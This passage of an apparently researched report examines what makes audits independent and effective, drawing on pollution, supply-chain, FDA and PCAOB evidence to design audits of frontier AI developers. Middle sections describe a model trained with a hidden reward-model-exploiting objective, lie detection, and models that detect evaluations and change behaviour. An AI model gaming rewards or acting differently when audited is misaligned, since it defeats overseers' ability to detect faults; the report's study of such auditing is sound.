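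The reform also did not increase the number of plants that submitted to an audit. Around 30% filed no report in a given year, and the researchers saw signs that especially dirty plants in the ordinary system were avoiding audits. A voluntary scheme for AI developers would be even more vulnerable to this problem, since Gujarat's regulator could at least threaten to close a plant that refused.

### Which change made the difference

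Every plant in the reformed system received the whole package, so the researchers could not measure the effect of each part. They had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they expected some parts to fail on their own. Without re-checks, auditors could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

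They could rule out that the reform had merely attracted better auditors. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed system. This also makes it unlikely that higher income alone improved their work, because a firm could have spent the extra money on its other audits too.

Some evidence supports two parts of the reform, the accuracy bonus and the re-checks. When the bonus began, reported pollution in the reformed system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary system. But the researchers had not randomised the bonus, and something else may have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently re-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the ordinary system, perhaps because they realised that re-checks could happen there too.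 Duflo and colleagues treat this result as tentative.

Sponsors of AI audits who want the same benefit should therefore be cautious about adopting only the cheapest part, the re-checks. Re-checking one audit in five is a strong deterrent only if each auditor does many audits. If the colleges selected plants independently, an auditor who invented readings at 15 plants would have a 96% chance of at least one re-check. An AI auditor with two clients would have a 36% chance, and its sponsors would have to re-check about four audits in five to reach 96%. The developer would also have to preserve the exact model version so that a second team could repeat the tests.

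Random assignment is harder to copy because it requires a pool of qualified auditors and an authority whose choice the developer cannot refuse. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for auditors who must put a lot of effort into learning about a client. This probably applies to frontier AI, where an auditor has to understand a developer's internal systems before it can find many problems.

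### From experiment to policy

The Gujarat regulator adopted much of the reform. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the regulator acted on the recommendation to assign auditors at random and pay them a predetermined fee. The regulator approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie. The new guidelines also require someone to double-check auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants, so neither the regulator's staff nor the auditors can influence who audits a plant.

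Research money paid the auditors in the experiment. Under the permanent scheme, plants pay the fixed fee themselves but do not choose their auditor. AI developers could likewise pay for their audits without choosing the auditor or negotiating the fee, but the experiment did not test an arrangement in which the audited party pays. J-PAL describes the statewide adoption but gives no measurement of whether audits became more accurate.

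India's national government issued Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, which criticises gaps in how the rules allocate authority and provide transparency. The rules include provisions for assigning auditors at random, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. 3ie credits the Gujarat research with informing national discussions of good practice, but that does not show that the research led to the rules.

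Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warned that the results might weaken after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. A permanent AI scheme would need to rotate its re-checkers or occasionally test them too.

### How a client affects an auditor's judgement

In Gujarat, auditors probably knew some of their readings were false. An honest auditor may also favour a client without realising it, particularly when the evidence is ambiguous.

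In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. They told half the auditors to imagine that the company in question had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor. They also valued the company's position slightly more favourably, but that difference was not statistically significant.

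The effect is modest, but the manipulation was weak because the auditors had no real client and nothing to gain. They also had unusual reasons to be careful. The consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and all of them had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. Because the experiment had no neutral group, it does not show whether the company's auditors were too lenient, the investor's auditors were too strict, or both. Auditors commissioned by AI deployers might therefore also be biased.

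The researchers also varied whether auditors judged the company's accounts before or after working out their own answer. The order made no significant difference. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that asking an AI auditor to form a view before reading the developer's safety case would remove the bias, though doing so may still be sensible.

Two further experiments used members of the public and students. In each, 112 people worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. Everyone read the same information about a fictional company. The agents advised their clients and then privately estimated the company's value. They earned a bonus if this estimate was close to the $14 million valuation made by a panel of finance and accounting professors.

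In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Agents who received a fixed fee were biased too, although they could earn more only by estimating accurately. The researchers had predicted that agents with a larger financial stake would be more biased, but the differences between pay schemes were not significant. With only about nine agents in each combination of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

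Pay did affect the advice agents gave. Those who hoped for future business endorsed the client's valuation unchanged only 17% of the time, compared with about half the time for other agents. Most of the changes they proposed moved the price further in the client's favour.

Agents knew that their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by an average of $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

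In the other experiment, Moore and colleagues paid every agent a fixed fee and varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met the client, some only exchanged papers, and some spent a few minutes getting acquainted. Sellers' agents again gave much higher private valuations than buyers' agents ($16.5 million versus $11.3 million). Closer contact did not significantly increase the bias. The agents were also overconfident, since 57% bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' but only 25% were right.

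These agents began as advocates, which professional auditors are not supposed to be, so the size of the bias may differ for auditors. The results still suggest that a fixed fee is not enough to prevent bias if the auditor thinks of the developer as its client. Disclosing the conflict and asking the auditor to be objective may not be enough either, because people who underestimate their bias will not fully correct for it. Re-checks are more promising because they do not depend on auditors noticing their own bias.

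### Searching for a hidden objective

AI researchers have concentrated on whether auditors can find a fault at all. In 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without telling them the objective. Anthropic first taught the model about flaws in reward models, the automated scorers that developers use in training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model learned to do whatever it believed such a scorer would rate highly, including things it had not been trained to do.

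Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective. Their methods included searching the data, prompting the model to behave in revealing ways, and examining its internal workings. The fourth team had only API access and did not find the objective.

This is the most direct evidence that access helps auditors find a serious hidden fault, but it comes from one model and only one team with limited access. Even if all four teams had been equally likely to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that the single failure would be the API team's. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so we cannot tell from this result which was more valuable. The difference matters because developers could often share training records without handing over the weights.

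### Measuring the value of access

In a November 2026 study, Goyal and colleagues used small neural networks as auditors, which let them vary access far more finely than Anthropic had. They ran each combination of access, data and computing power 64 times with different random starting points. Repeating the runs gives a much better idea of how luck affects the result, but neural networks cannot show how a human team plans an investigation.

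When the auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, greater access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the other resources, while a larger auditor network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. The gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs to see enough of them.

Another test measured whether auditors could spot a false response. The developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored 0.50, where 0.50 is chance and 1.00 is perfect, however many queries they made. Showing them the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average, and showing them the last internal layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer closest to the input added 0.05.

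Access to the internal layer closest to the output gave auditors nearly all the benefit of internal access when detecting lies by language models. Auditors trained on 100 conversations with that layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 of auditors with 3,000 conversations and no internal access. Those with 3,000 conversations and one layer scored 0.98. Increasing the number of conversations from 100 to 3,000 helped much more without internal access than with it. Sponsors who fail to negotiate deep access can therefore make up for some of what they lose by paying for more testing, at least for detecting lies.

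The lie detectors worked poorly on unfamiliar lies. With the most data and access, their average score fell from 0.99 on the type of lie they had learned to 0.67 on new types, and two of the models scored close to chance on one type. More access made performance worse on some new types, perhaps because the detectors learned details specific to the training examples. An auditor that tests its tools only on familiar faults will overestimate how well those tools work on a developer's next model.

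Auditors who saw only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on one language model and 0.78 on another, so an access rule that works for one developer may be too weak for another. Some of the reported scores are also higher than a real auditor should expect, because the researchers took the best of the 64 runs on the test data, and an auditor would not know which run was best.

### Audits the developer cannot recognise

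A developer that knows which queries come from an auditor can treat them differently. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements in its public ad library, ran the same searches itself and deleted what they turned up. This made the library look cleaner to the regulators without Meta having to check its advertisements systematically.

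Godinot and colleagues' protocol hides the auditor's questions among many others. The auditor and provider first agree on a large set of possible questions. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers with a cryptographic record, so it cannot change them later. The auditor then retrieves the answers to a random subset using private information retrieval, which lets someone look up a database entry without revealing which one. Each lookup in a one-gibibyte database takes about a tenth of a second.

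The method does not directly detect lies, but it means that a provider has to tell more of them. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model gives favourable decisions to two groups at similar rates. In an ordinary audit, the smallest number of answers the provider must change is

(actual gap − permitted gap) × number of queries in the smaller group

With 200 queries per group, a provider can hide an excess gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. Under the new protocol, it must reduce the gap across the whole agreed set because it does not know which answers the auditor will see.

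The auditor catches false answers with canaries, queries whose true answers it already knows from another source, such as the public version of the model. If the provider changes m of n answers, the chance that at least one of k canaries reveals it is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a canary. With two changes among 400 answers, five canaries and q at 80%, the chance of detection is only 2%.

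Godinot and colleagues trained small classifiers on three public datasets and calculated how a provider could hide half of the gap between groups. Their best result came from data on criminal defendants, grouped by race. In an ordinary audit, the provider had to change 39 of 1,389 answers, and 50 canaries would catch it 68% of the time. Under the hidden protocol, it had to change 156 of 2,778 answers, and 50 canaries would catch it 90% of the time. Detection was very weak when one group was small and the gap slight. In a dataset of hateful posts, the chance of detection with 50 canaries rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

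These detection rates come from the formulas, not from real providers' attempts to cheat. The figure of 156 changes also rests on a very cautious bound, which requires the provider to remove the whole gap to guarantee an 80% chance of passing. An ordinary statistical approximation suggests about 94 changes would give the provider the same chance. Fifty canaries would then catch it roughly 75% of the time, only a small improvement on the ordinary audit.

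The protocol also conceals less from the provider than its name suggests. The provider knows that an audit is taking place and has seen every possible question, so it could behave well on the agreed set and differently towards customers. Canaries taken from the public service can reveal this if the provider does not recognise them. Goyal and colleagues also cite research showing that language models often detect evaluations. A model could then change its behaviour across the whole set, even if its developer were honest. Auditors would need queries that resemble ordinary use, and preferably records of real use.

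Gujarat's auditors faced a simpler version of this problem. Plants arranged audit visits in advance and could run their pollution controls properly that day, so the colleges came unannounced. An AI auditor could similarly test the public service through ordinary accounts, but only for models the developer has released.

### Whether an auditor needs both

The experiments support parts of the claim that auditors find little without access and report little without independence, but not as a general rule.

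Independent auditors can sometimes learn a lot without special access. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors, with the same equipment, and found widespread violations that the auditors had not reported. Goyal and colleagues' neural networks could accurately estimate gaps between groups from a model's outputs. Deeper access helped when the outputs could not reveal the fault, as with a substituted response. An audit's sponsors should therefore decide what they want to know before they negotiate access.

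Auditors who lack independence may also fail to look for faults. Those in Gujarat could enter the plants and take samples, but many seem to have skipped the work because the fee did not cover it. DeAngelo's definition of audit quality separates discovering a fault from reporting it, but a dependent auditor can do worse at both. The agents in the laboratory experiments, by contrast, sincerely believed much of their biased advice, so a rule that auditors must publish everything they find would not have corrected the bias.

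As an invented example, suppose deeper access raises the share of faults an auditor finds from 30% to 80%, and independence raises the share of those it reports from 40% to 90%. Customers then learn of 12% of faults with neither, 32% with access alone, 27% with independence alone and 72% with both. If a dependent auditor also makes less effort and finds only 50% of faults despite deeper access, customers learn of 20%, so most of the benefit of access is lost unless the auditor is also independent.

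Neither group of experiments tests auditors' incentives and access together. Duflo and colleagues changed auditors' incentives but not their access. In Anthropic's exercise, the teams had different levels of access, but their task was to find the fault. Goyal and colleagues' neural networks had no clients. Researchers could test incentives and access together by planting faults in openly available models, then randomly varying how much of the model each audit team sees and whether the model's supposed developer decides on the team's next contract.

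Such an experiment would have to be much larger than Anthropic's. Researchers would need about 42 independent attempts in each group to distinguish reliably between auditors who report 60% of faults and auditors who report 30%. Finding out whether access helps independent auditors more than dependent ones would take several times as many. Planting multiple faults in each model would reduce the number of teams required, but not proportionally, because a team that misses one fault is more likely to miss the next.

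## Statistical studies of audit quality

Few researchers can run experiments on hundreds of auditors, but auditing companies and regulators keep records of thousands of ordinary audits. Several groups have used these records to study what makes an auditor find more faults. Their main difficulty is separating the auditor's effect on the number of findings from the site's. An auditor who reports 60% of the faults at a factory with 10 will record six findings, as will one who reports 30% at a factory with 20.

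In Gujarat, re-checks by engineering colleges let researchers distinguish pollution by the plants from dishonesty by their auditors. Researchers without an independent measurement usually compare different auditors at the same site or look at later events, such as product recalls.

### Training, experience and who pays

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), the largest study of private auditors, analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions in 5,819 factories that supply global brands. One large auditing company carried out all the audits between 2004 and 2009, in 66 countries, with about 70% in China. The auditors checked for problems such as child labour, underpayment and blocked fire exits, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

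The researchers compared audits of the same factory by different teams. They adjusted for the year, the size of the team and how many times the company had already audited the factory, among other things.

| Difference between audits | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team's best-trained member had taken one more in-house course | 2% more |
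| All-female team instead of all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | 7% more |
| The supplier or its agent paid instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Unannounced visit | 3% more, possibly by chance |

Experience helped up to a point. The predicted number of violations rose from 6.1 when the longest-serving team member had two years at the company to 6.7 at six years, then levelled off. Courses on skills such as spotting falsified payrolls made a clear difference, but graduate degrees did not.

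The main threat to these estimates is that the company may have matched particular auditors to particular factories. Its managers said they assigned people by language, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor, and the researchers found no sign that this biased the results. A returning auditor may also find fewer violations partly because the factory has fixed what that auditor looks for. The average number of violations fell from 9.1 at a factory's first audit to 5.0 at its fourth.

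Two of the results depend on which audits are included. When Short and colleagues left out each factory's first audit, the effect of a returning auditor shrank to about 3% and the effect of a training course to about 1%, and neither was distinguishable from chance. The same happened when they left out audits that one person carried out alone. The effect of who paid for the audit remained in both cases.

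That effect is much smaller than the distortion in Gujarat, where plants both chose and paid their auditors. In the supply-chain data, the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. The industries and countries differ too much for a firm comparison, but the difference suggests that letting a developer pay for its audit does less harm if the developer's customers control the rest of the arrangement.

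A strict team may record trivial or doubtful violations, so a longer list is not always more accurate. Short and colleagues suggest that teams with women may have recorded more violations because women notice more, apply rules more strictly, or hear more from the mostly female workforce in these industries, who may speak more openly to them. This last effect would differ in size at an AI company, but an audit team there should still consider whom the staff are likely to confide in.

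The training result is easier to apply to AI audits. AI auditors tend to be hired for technical knowledge, and the factory data give modest support for also training them in auditing skills, such as recognising when a company has hand-picked the records it provides.

### Inspectors who keep coming back

In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) measured quality by recalls instead of violation counts. They linked seven years of FDA inspections of medical device plants to later recalls, and estimated how a plant's recall risk changed with the inspection's outcome and the investigator's history at that plant. Ball argues in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that recalls are a more objective measure because they are hard to manipulate.

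Inspection outcomes predicted recalls in the online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, which covers 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2000 to 2006. Plants where the investigator saw no need for action had about a third less risk of a recall than plants where the FDA called for official action. But the outcomes became less reliable as an investigator returned to the same plant. The recall risk was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third visit than after the first.

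Recall risk also varied with the order of visits. Of 1,570 repeat visits, 1,147 were by the investigator who had done the plant's previous inspection, and the risk rose with these consecutive visits. The risk was about 40% lower when investigators returned after someone else had inspected the plant in between, but there were only 423 such visits, so the size of that reduction is uncertain.

Ball and colleagues tested whether the FDA had sent familiar investigators to plants it was already worried about. Neither recent recalls nor the result of the previous inspection predicted how well the next investigator knew the plant. Investigators had more experience at plants making the devices that need the strictest approval, but the main analysis adjusted for device type. Another problem is that companies issue nearly all recalls voluntarily, as Ball notes in The Conversation's *Recalls of medical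 devices and drugs are up*, so a familiar investigator who persuaded managers to admit more defects would also raise the number of recalls.

Returning investigators were about as likely as newcomers to call for official action, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. A regulator that tracked only how often its investigators issued severe findings might therefore have seen nothing wrong.

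When ten customers each send their own auditor to a supplier, the supplier is checked by different auditors without anyone planning it. Under a shared audit, the same firm may return every time, so the scheme has to require rotation. Ball estimates that sending a new investigator to every device inspection would cost the FDA less than $1 million a year. Frontier AI has too few qualified auditors to send a new one each time, but two teams could alternate, so that neither audits the same developer twice in a row and both keep most of their knowledge of its systems.

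### Drug inspections and later quality

There is less evidence on whether drug inspections predict later quality. Koon (2025) reports that Iris Wang and Gopesh Anand found fewer drug shortages after unfavourable FDA inspections, contrary to a 2016 GAO report. Bad findings may make plants fix problems that would later have stopped production. But the FDA may also be more lenient with plants whose drugs are already scarce, which could produce the same pattern.

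Longer gaps between inspections may also reduce compliance. A team led by Emily Cuddy of Duke University studied drug inspections from 2012 to 2022 and found lower compliance when more time had passed since the last inspection, according to RAPS's *FDA's lack of onsite inspections*. The true effect could be larger than it looks if the FDA normally visits risky plants sooner. But after the pandemic, the agency may have gone first to the plants that worried it most, which would exaggerate the effect.

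If the association is causal, a shared audit scheme should spend part of its savings on auditing more often. Ten customers who visit a supplier at different times observe it fairly regularly, while one shared visit every three years leaves a long gap. The gap would be a bigger problem for AI developers, whose systems change within weeks.

### Fatigue and the previous visit

An inspector's findings can also depend on their schedule. Ibanez and Toffel, in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, studied thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited more violations after visiting a business with poor compliance, and fewer as the day went on. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reports that citations fell 3.2% with each further inspection, so an inspector's fourth restaurant of the day would receive about 9% fewer citations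 than an equally clean first one. Inspections likely to run past the end of the shift produced 5.1% fewer citations.

The main alternative explanation is that kitchens really are cleaner or dirtier at different times of day. The pattern is still plausible for any work that requires sustained attention, including reading thousands of model transcripts on the short deadlines AI evaluators often face.

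AI auditors could isolate this bias more easily than food inspectors can, because a transcript does not change between readings. Two reviewers can read the same transcripts in different random orders, and any consistent difference between early and late readings comes from the reviewers. An auditor that assesses several developers should also vary which one it examines first, since a developer that does poorly may make the auditor stricter with the next.

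### Announced and unannounced drug inspections

The FDA often inspects US drug plants without warning but has usually given foreign plants notice, often weeks in advance. *FDA to Expand Unannounced Inspections of Foreign Facilities*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, reports that during announced foreign inspections the FDA has found signs that plants had removed paper records and deleted electronic files. Other plants may have done this carefully enough to escape detection.

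The FDA first tried unannounced inspections in India in 2014 and stopped the next year. The journalist Katherine Eban (2019) calls this pilot successful and its end inexplicable, but her account is reporting rather than a controlled comparison. FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022) reports that practical obstacles, such as unreliable transport and the need for escorts in restricted economic zones, had previously discouraged such visits.

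Congress ordered a new pilot in its spending bill for 2022. By May 2024 the FDA had done 114 pilot inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025). In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign plants, including those that make food, but the agency gave few details of how, according to RAPS's *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections*. It did more unannounced drug inspections in India and China in fiscal year 2026 than in fiscal year 2025, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

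These figures show how often the FDA arrived unannounced, but not whether unannounced inspections found more problems. The Indian pilot was also too small and unevenly split to answer that question. Even if announced inspections led to the FDA's most serious classification 13% of the time and unannounced ones 26% of the time, a comparison of the 94 unannounced inspections with the other 20 would have at most a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference.

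Cruder comparisons can mislead. Xtalks' *Unannounced FDA Inspections Expand Abroad* reports that serious deficiencies were more than twice as common at overseas sites as at US ones, even though the overseas sites had notice. This is more likely to be because the plants differ than because giving notice leads inspectors to find more.

Trends have the same weakness. Chemical Industry Digest's *Indian Pharmaceutical Production Units Excel in 2023 US Inspections* cites an industry report in which the share of inspections of Indian plants ending in the most serious classification fell from 26% in 2014 to 13% in 2023. The industry credits better manufacturing, but the first pilot of surprise visits was also in 2014 and may have raised that year's figure.

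George Ball (2025), the lead author of the device study, told a US Senate committee about a better way to compare plants. He and his colleagues matched generic drugs with the same active ingredient, dosage form and route of administration, then linked each drug to its factory and to reports of serious harm. Differences in harm between matched drugs probably come from how the factories made them. Ball's co-researcher Gray told the Kelley School of Business that advance notice of inspections may let overseas plants hide problems. That is a reasonable explanation for differences between Indian and American plants, but the plants also differ in many other ways that matching the drugs does not control for.

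The supply-chain audits provide the best estimate of the effect of surprise because they allow comparisons between visits to the same factory. Auditors recorded 3% more violations on unannounced visits than on announced ones, with a plausible range from 1% fewer to 7% more. Excluding each factory's first audit raised the estimate to 8%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Surprise probably matters more for faults that staff can easily hide, such as a deleted file, than for those they can't, such as a missing fire exit. The FDA could measure the effect properly by randomly choosing which routine inspections to announce.

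An embedded evaluator cannot easily surprise a frontier developer, because the developer has to create accounts and arrange staff interviews. But the two could agree in advance on only the dates and general scope, and the evaluator could then pick the logs, incidents or training runs at random on the day. The developer would have to preserve complete records, including those it expected nobody to request.

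### Re-checking financial audits

Financial auditing has a permanent system of re-checks. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after scandals such as Enron to inspect the firms that audit US-listed companies. Its inspectors review selected audits and report how many had serious deficiencies, meaning the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the deficiency rates for the six largest firms.

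| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Deficiency rates at other firms tend to be higher. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 39% of audits in 2024 across all the firms it inspected. It found faults in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits it selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

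A company's accounts can be correct even if the audit was deficient. Inspectors often cannot tell whether the accounts are correct, because they have the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but no direct access to its managers or books. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the accounting industry's own Center for Audit Quality, notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. The six firms' rates imply that about 39 of those audits were deficient. The other 38 or so sets of accounts may also have contained errors, since nobody rechecked most of them.

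The rate also does not describe a firm's audits as a whole. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), the board chose 48 of the 64 audits because it thought them risky, 12 at random and four to examine particular topics. It then reviewed only part of each. All three deficient audits came from the risky group, so Deloitte's overall rate may well be below 5%. None of the 24 randomly chosen audits that the board reviewed in 2024 and 2025 was deficient, but that sample is too small to confirm a rate below 5%, because it is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%.

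Changes over time are the hardest to interpret. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), the combined deficiency rate for the four largest firms fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025, a drop that would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. EY credits its $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The blog's contributor suspects that inspectors have become more lenient, since the government has replaced most of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can challenge findings before publication, and the law keeps those challenges secret, so outsiders cannot see whether the board dropped any findings in response.

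The contributor admits that this is speculation. Based on earlier trends, the rate in 2025 would have been 14% to 17%, so some real improvement is likely. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a survey of audit regulators in 52 jurisdictions, which found that inspectors have reported problems in more listed-company audits since 2022. This is weak evidence in the other direction, and those regulators also differ in strictness.

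An AI scheme could copy the PCAOB's method fairly cheaply. A second auditor would review the first one's files to see whether the evidence supported the conclusions, without needing new access from the developer. This would catch an evaluator that declared a model safe after too few tests, but not one that missed something because the developer never disclosed it. The second auditor would have to repeat some tests on the model itself to catch that. With perhaps ten deep audits a year, the scheme could review every file, and it should publish each review instead of a percentage, which would vary widely from year to year.

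The scheme would also need to check whether its reviewers were becoming more lenient. It could occasionally give them old audit files without the original reviewers' verdicts. If they consistently found fewer problems than the original reviewers did, the standard of review would have changed, since the audits would be the same. The PCAOB could do this now with files from 2023.

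## Investigations of reliance failures

Statistical studies can compare thousands of audits, but they rarely explain why a particular one failed. Official investigators can find out who examined a supplier, who relied on the result and what happened to any warnings. But they start only after something has gone badly wrong, and nobody investigates the audits that customers relied on safely, so their reports don't give a failure rate. For example, if four disasters involved shared audits and two involved separate ones, but customers had relied on 40,000 shared audits and only 1,000 separate ones, the separate audits would have failed 20 times as often despite being involved in fewer disasters.

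Investigators also know the outcome when they judge an earlier check, which can make an auditor's mistake look more obvious than it was.

### Heparin

In late 2007, dialysis patients in the US began to have severe allergic-type reactions to heparin from Baxter, one of the country's two largest suppliers. The active ingredient came from Changzhou SPL, a Chinese joint venture of the US firm Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL). Somebody further up the supply chain had apparently mixed the raw heparin with oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, which passed for heparin in the standard tests. The substitute cost about $20 a kilogram to make, compared with $2,000 for crude heparin, according to an FDA official cited in the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Staff Testimony* (2008).

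The subcommittee's staff attributed at least 81 deaths to contaminated heparin. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), however, found that the FDA could not link any individual death to the contaminated drug, because the data were limited and patients' existing illnesses might have killed them.

| Date | Who checked | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | FDA | A different plant with a similar name | In compliance |
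| December 2002 | Wyeth, a drug company | Changzhou SPL, as a possible supplier | Baxter later relied on this audit |
| June 2004 | FDA | Baxter's application to use Changzhou SPL, with no inspection | Approved |
| September 2007 | Baxter | Changzhou SPL, against good manufacturing practice (GMP) | A few minor deviations |
| February 2008 | FDA | Changzhou SPL, against GMP | Serious deviations; the FDA blocked imports |

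Baxter bought Wyeth's heparin business shortly after Wyeth's audit. It began receiving the ingredient from Changzhou in 2004 but did not visit the plant until 2007. Baxter's chief executive, Robert Parkinson, told Congress that the company should have done its own audit first. He added that Baxter had tested every batch, more than regulators required, but with the official tests, which the contaminant could pass.

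The FDA normally inspected a new plant before approving it. When an FDA chemist requested an inspection of Changzhou SPL Pharmaceutical, he chose "Changzhou Pharmaceutical" from a menu instead. He entered the correct reference numbers for the application and the plant, but the software did not compare them with the name. The official who received the request saw that the FDA had inspected Changzhou Pharmaceutical in 2002 and decided that another visit was unnecessary. Changzhou Pharmaceutical's plant made a simple diuretic and an antibiotic, and had no record of extracting drugs from animal tissue.

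China's drug regulator was probably not checking the plant either. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012) reports that the plant was not registered with the regulator because China classified it as a chemical plant.

Baxter's own audit of the plant worked little better than relying on Wyeth's audit had. According to testimony in Vote Smart's *Hearing of the Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee*, Baxter sent one person for one day, while the FDA sent two people for five days. Baxter accepted the plant's corrections on 26 February 2008, the same day the FDA finished an inspection that led it to block the plant's products. The FDA's inspectors had more reason to be suspicious because they knew that patients had died. Even so, the congressional investigator who testified did not believe that the plant could have deteriorated so far in the five months between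 Baxter's audit and the FDA's inspection.

It is less clear that a better audit would have prevented the deaths. Woodcock told Congress that an inspection in 2004 would not have, since the contamination began later and also affected other suppliers. Parkinson made a similar argument about a further Baxter audit. Both had an obvious interest in saying so, but the subcommittee's staff, who were highly critical of Baxter and the FDA, agreed that an inspection in 2004 could not have detected the contaminant. According to GAO, SPL later tested its past supply and found that the earliest contaminated material dated from 2006, so the contaminant had already entered the supply chain when Baxter's auditor arrived in September 2007.

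That auditor might not have identified the contaminant but could have noticed how poorly the plant controlled its suppliers. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2008) states that the plant had used crude heparin from a workshop it had found "unacceptable" in its own preliminary audit, and had shipped the resulting ingredient to the US. Baxter had accepted SPL's assurance that it audited its workshops every year, without checking what SPL did with the results.

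Nobody outside the supply chain got a full view of it. Even after the crisis, Baxter's investigators could not get into the workshops or the consolidators (the firms that combine the workshops' output). Two consolidators also refused the FDA full access, and one of them would not show inspectors its laboratory or records. The FDA nevertheless classified both inspections as "no action indicated", according to GAO. Anyone who later saw only the classification would have thought the inspectors had found nothing wrong. An audit of an AI developer should record a refusal of access as a separate finding, so that a deployer cannot mistake it for a clean report.

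The most direct remedy was a better test. *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis* (Szajek, Chess and colleagues, 2016) describes how the organisation that sets US drug standards introduced new identity tests within three months and revised the standard again in 2009 and 2014. The newer methods can detect the contaminant at levels as low as 0.1% of a sample. The FDA also opened offices abroad, and Congress gave it wider powers to inspect suppliers and their records. The industry's response included Rx-360.

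### Valsartan

The contaminant in heparin was probably added fraudulently, whereas the impurity in valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, came from an unintended chemical reaction. Companies and regulators in many countries missed the valsartan impurity for more than six years.

In November 2011, the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai approved a new way of making valsartan's active ingredient, which it hoped would cost less and yield more. The process used sodium nitrite to destroy a leftover reagent in the presence of the solvent dimethylformamide. This solvent can break down into dimethylamine, which reacts with the nitrite to form N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a probable human carcinogen. The European Medicines Agency's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) explains this reaction and reports that the same kind of process later turned out to have contaminated related drugs.

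FDA inspectors recorded defects at Huahai in November 2016 and May 2017, before anyone knew about the NDMA (Brennan, 2018, *FDA Spotted Quality Defects at Valsartan Manufacturer Almost Two Years Before Recall*). An inspector recommended a formal warning letter in 2017, but managers overruled this and let the company try to fix the problems itself, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by BioPharma Dive. The FDA's leaders cautioned against drawing broad conclusions from such examples. A warning letter might have led the company to investigate its processes more thoroughly, but there is no evidence that the inspector had found the impurity.

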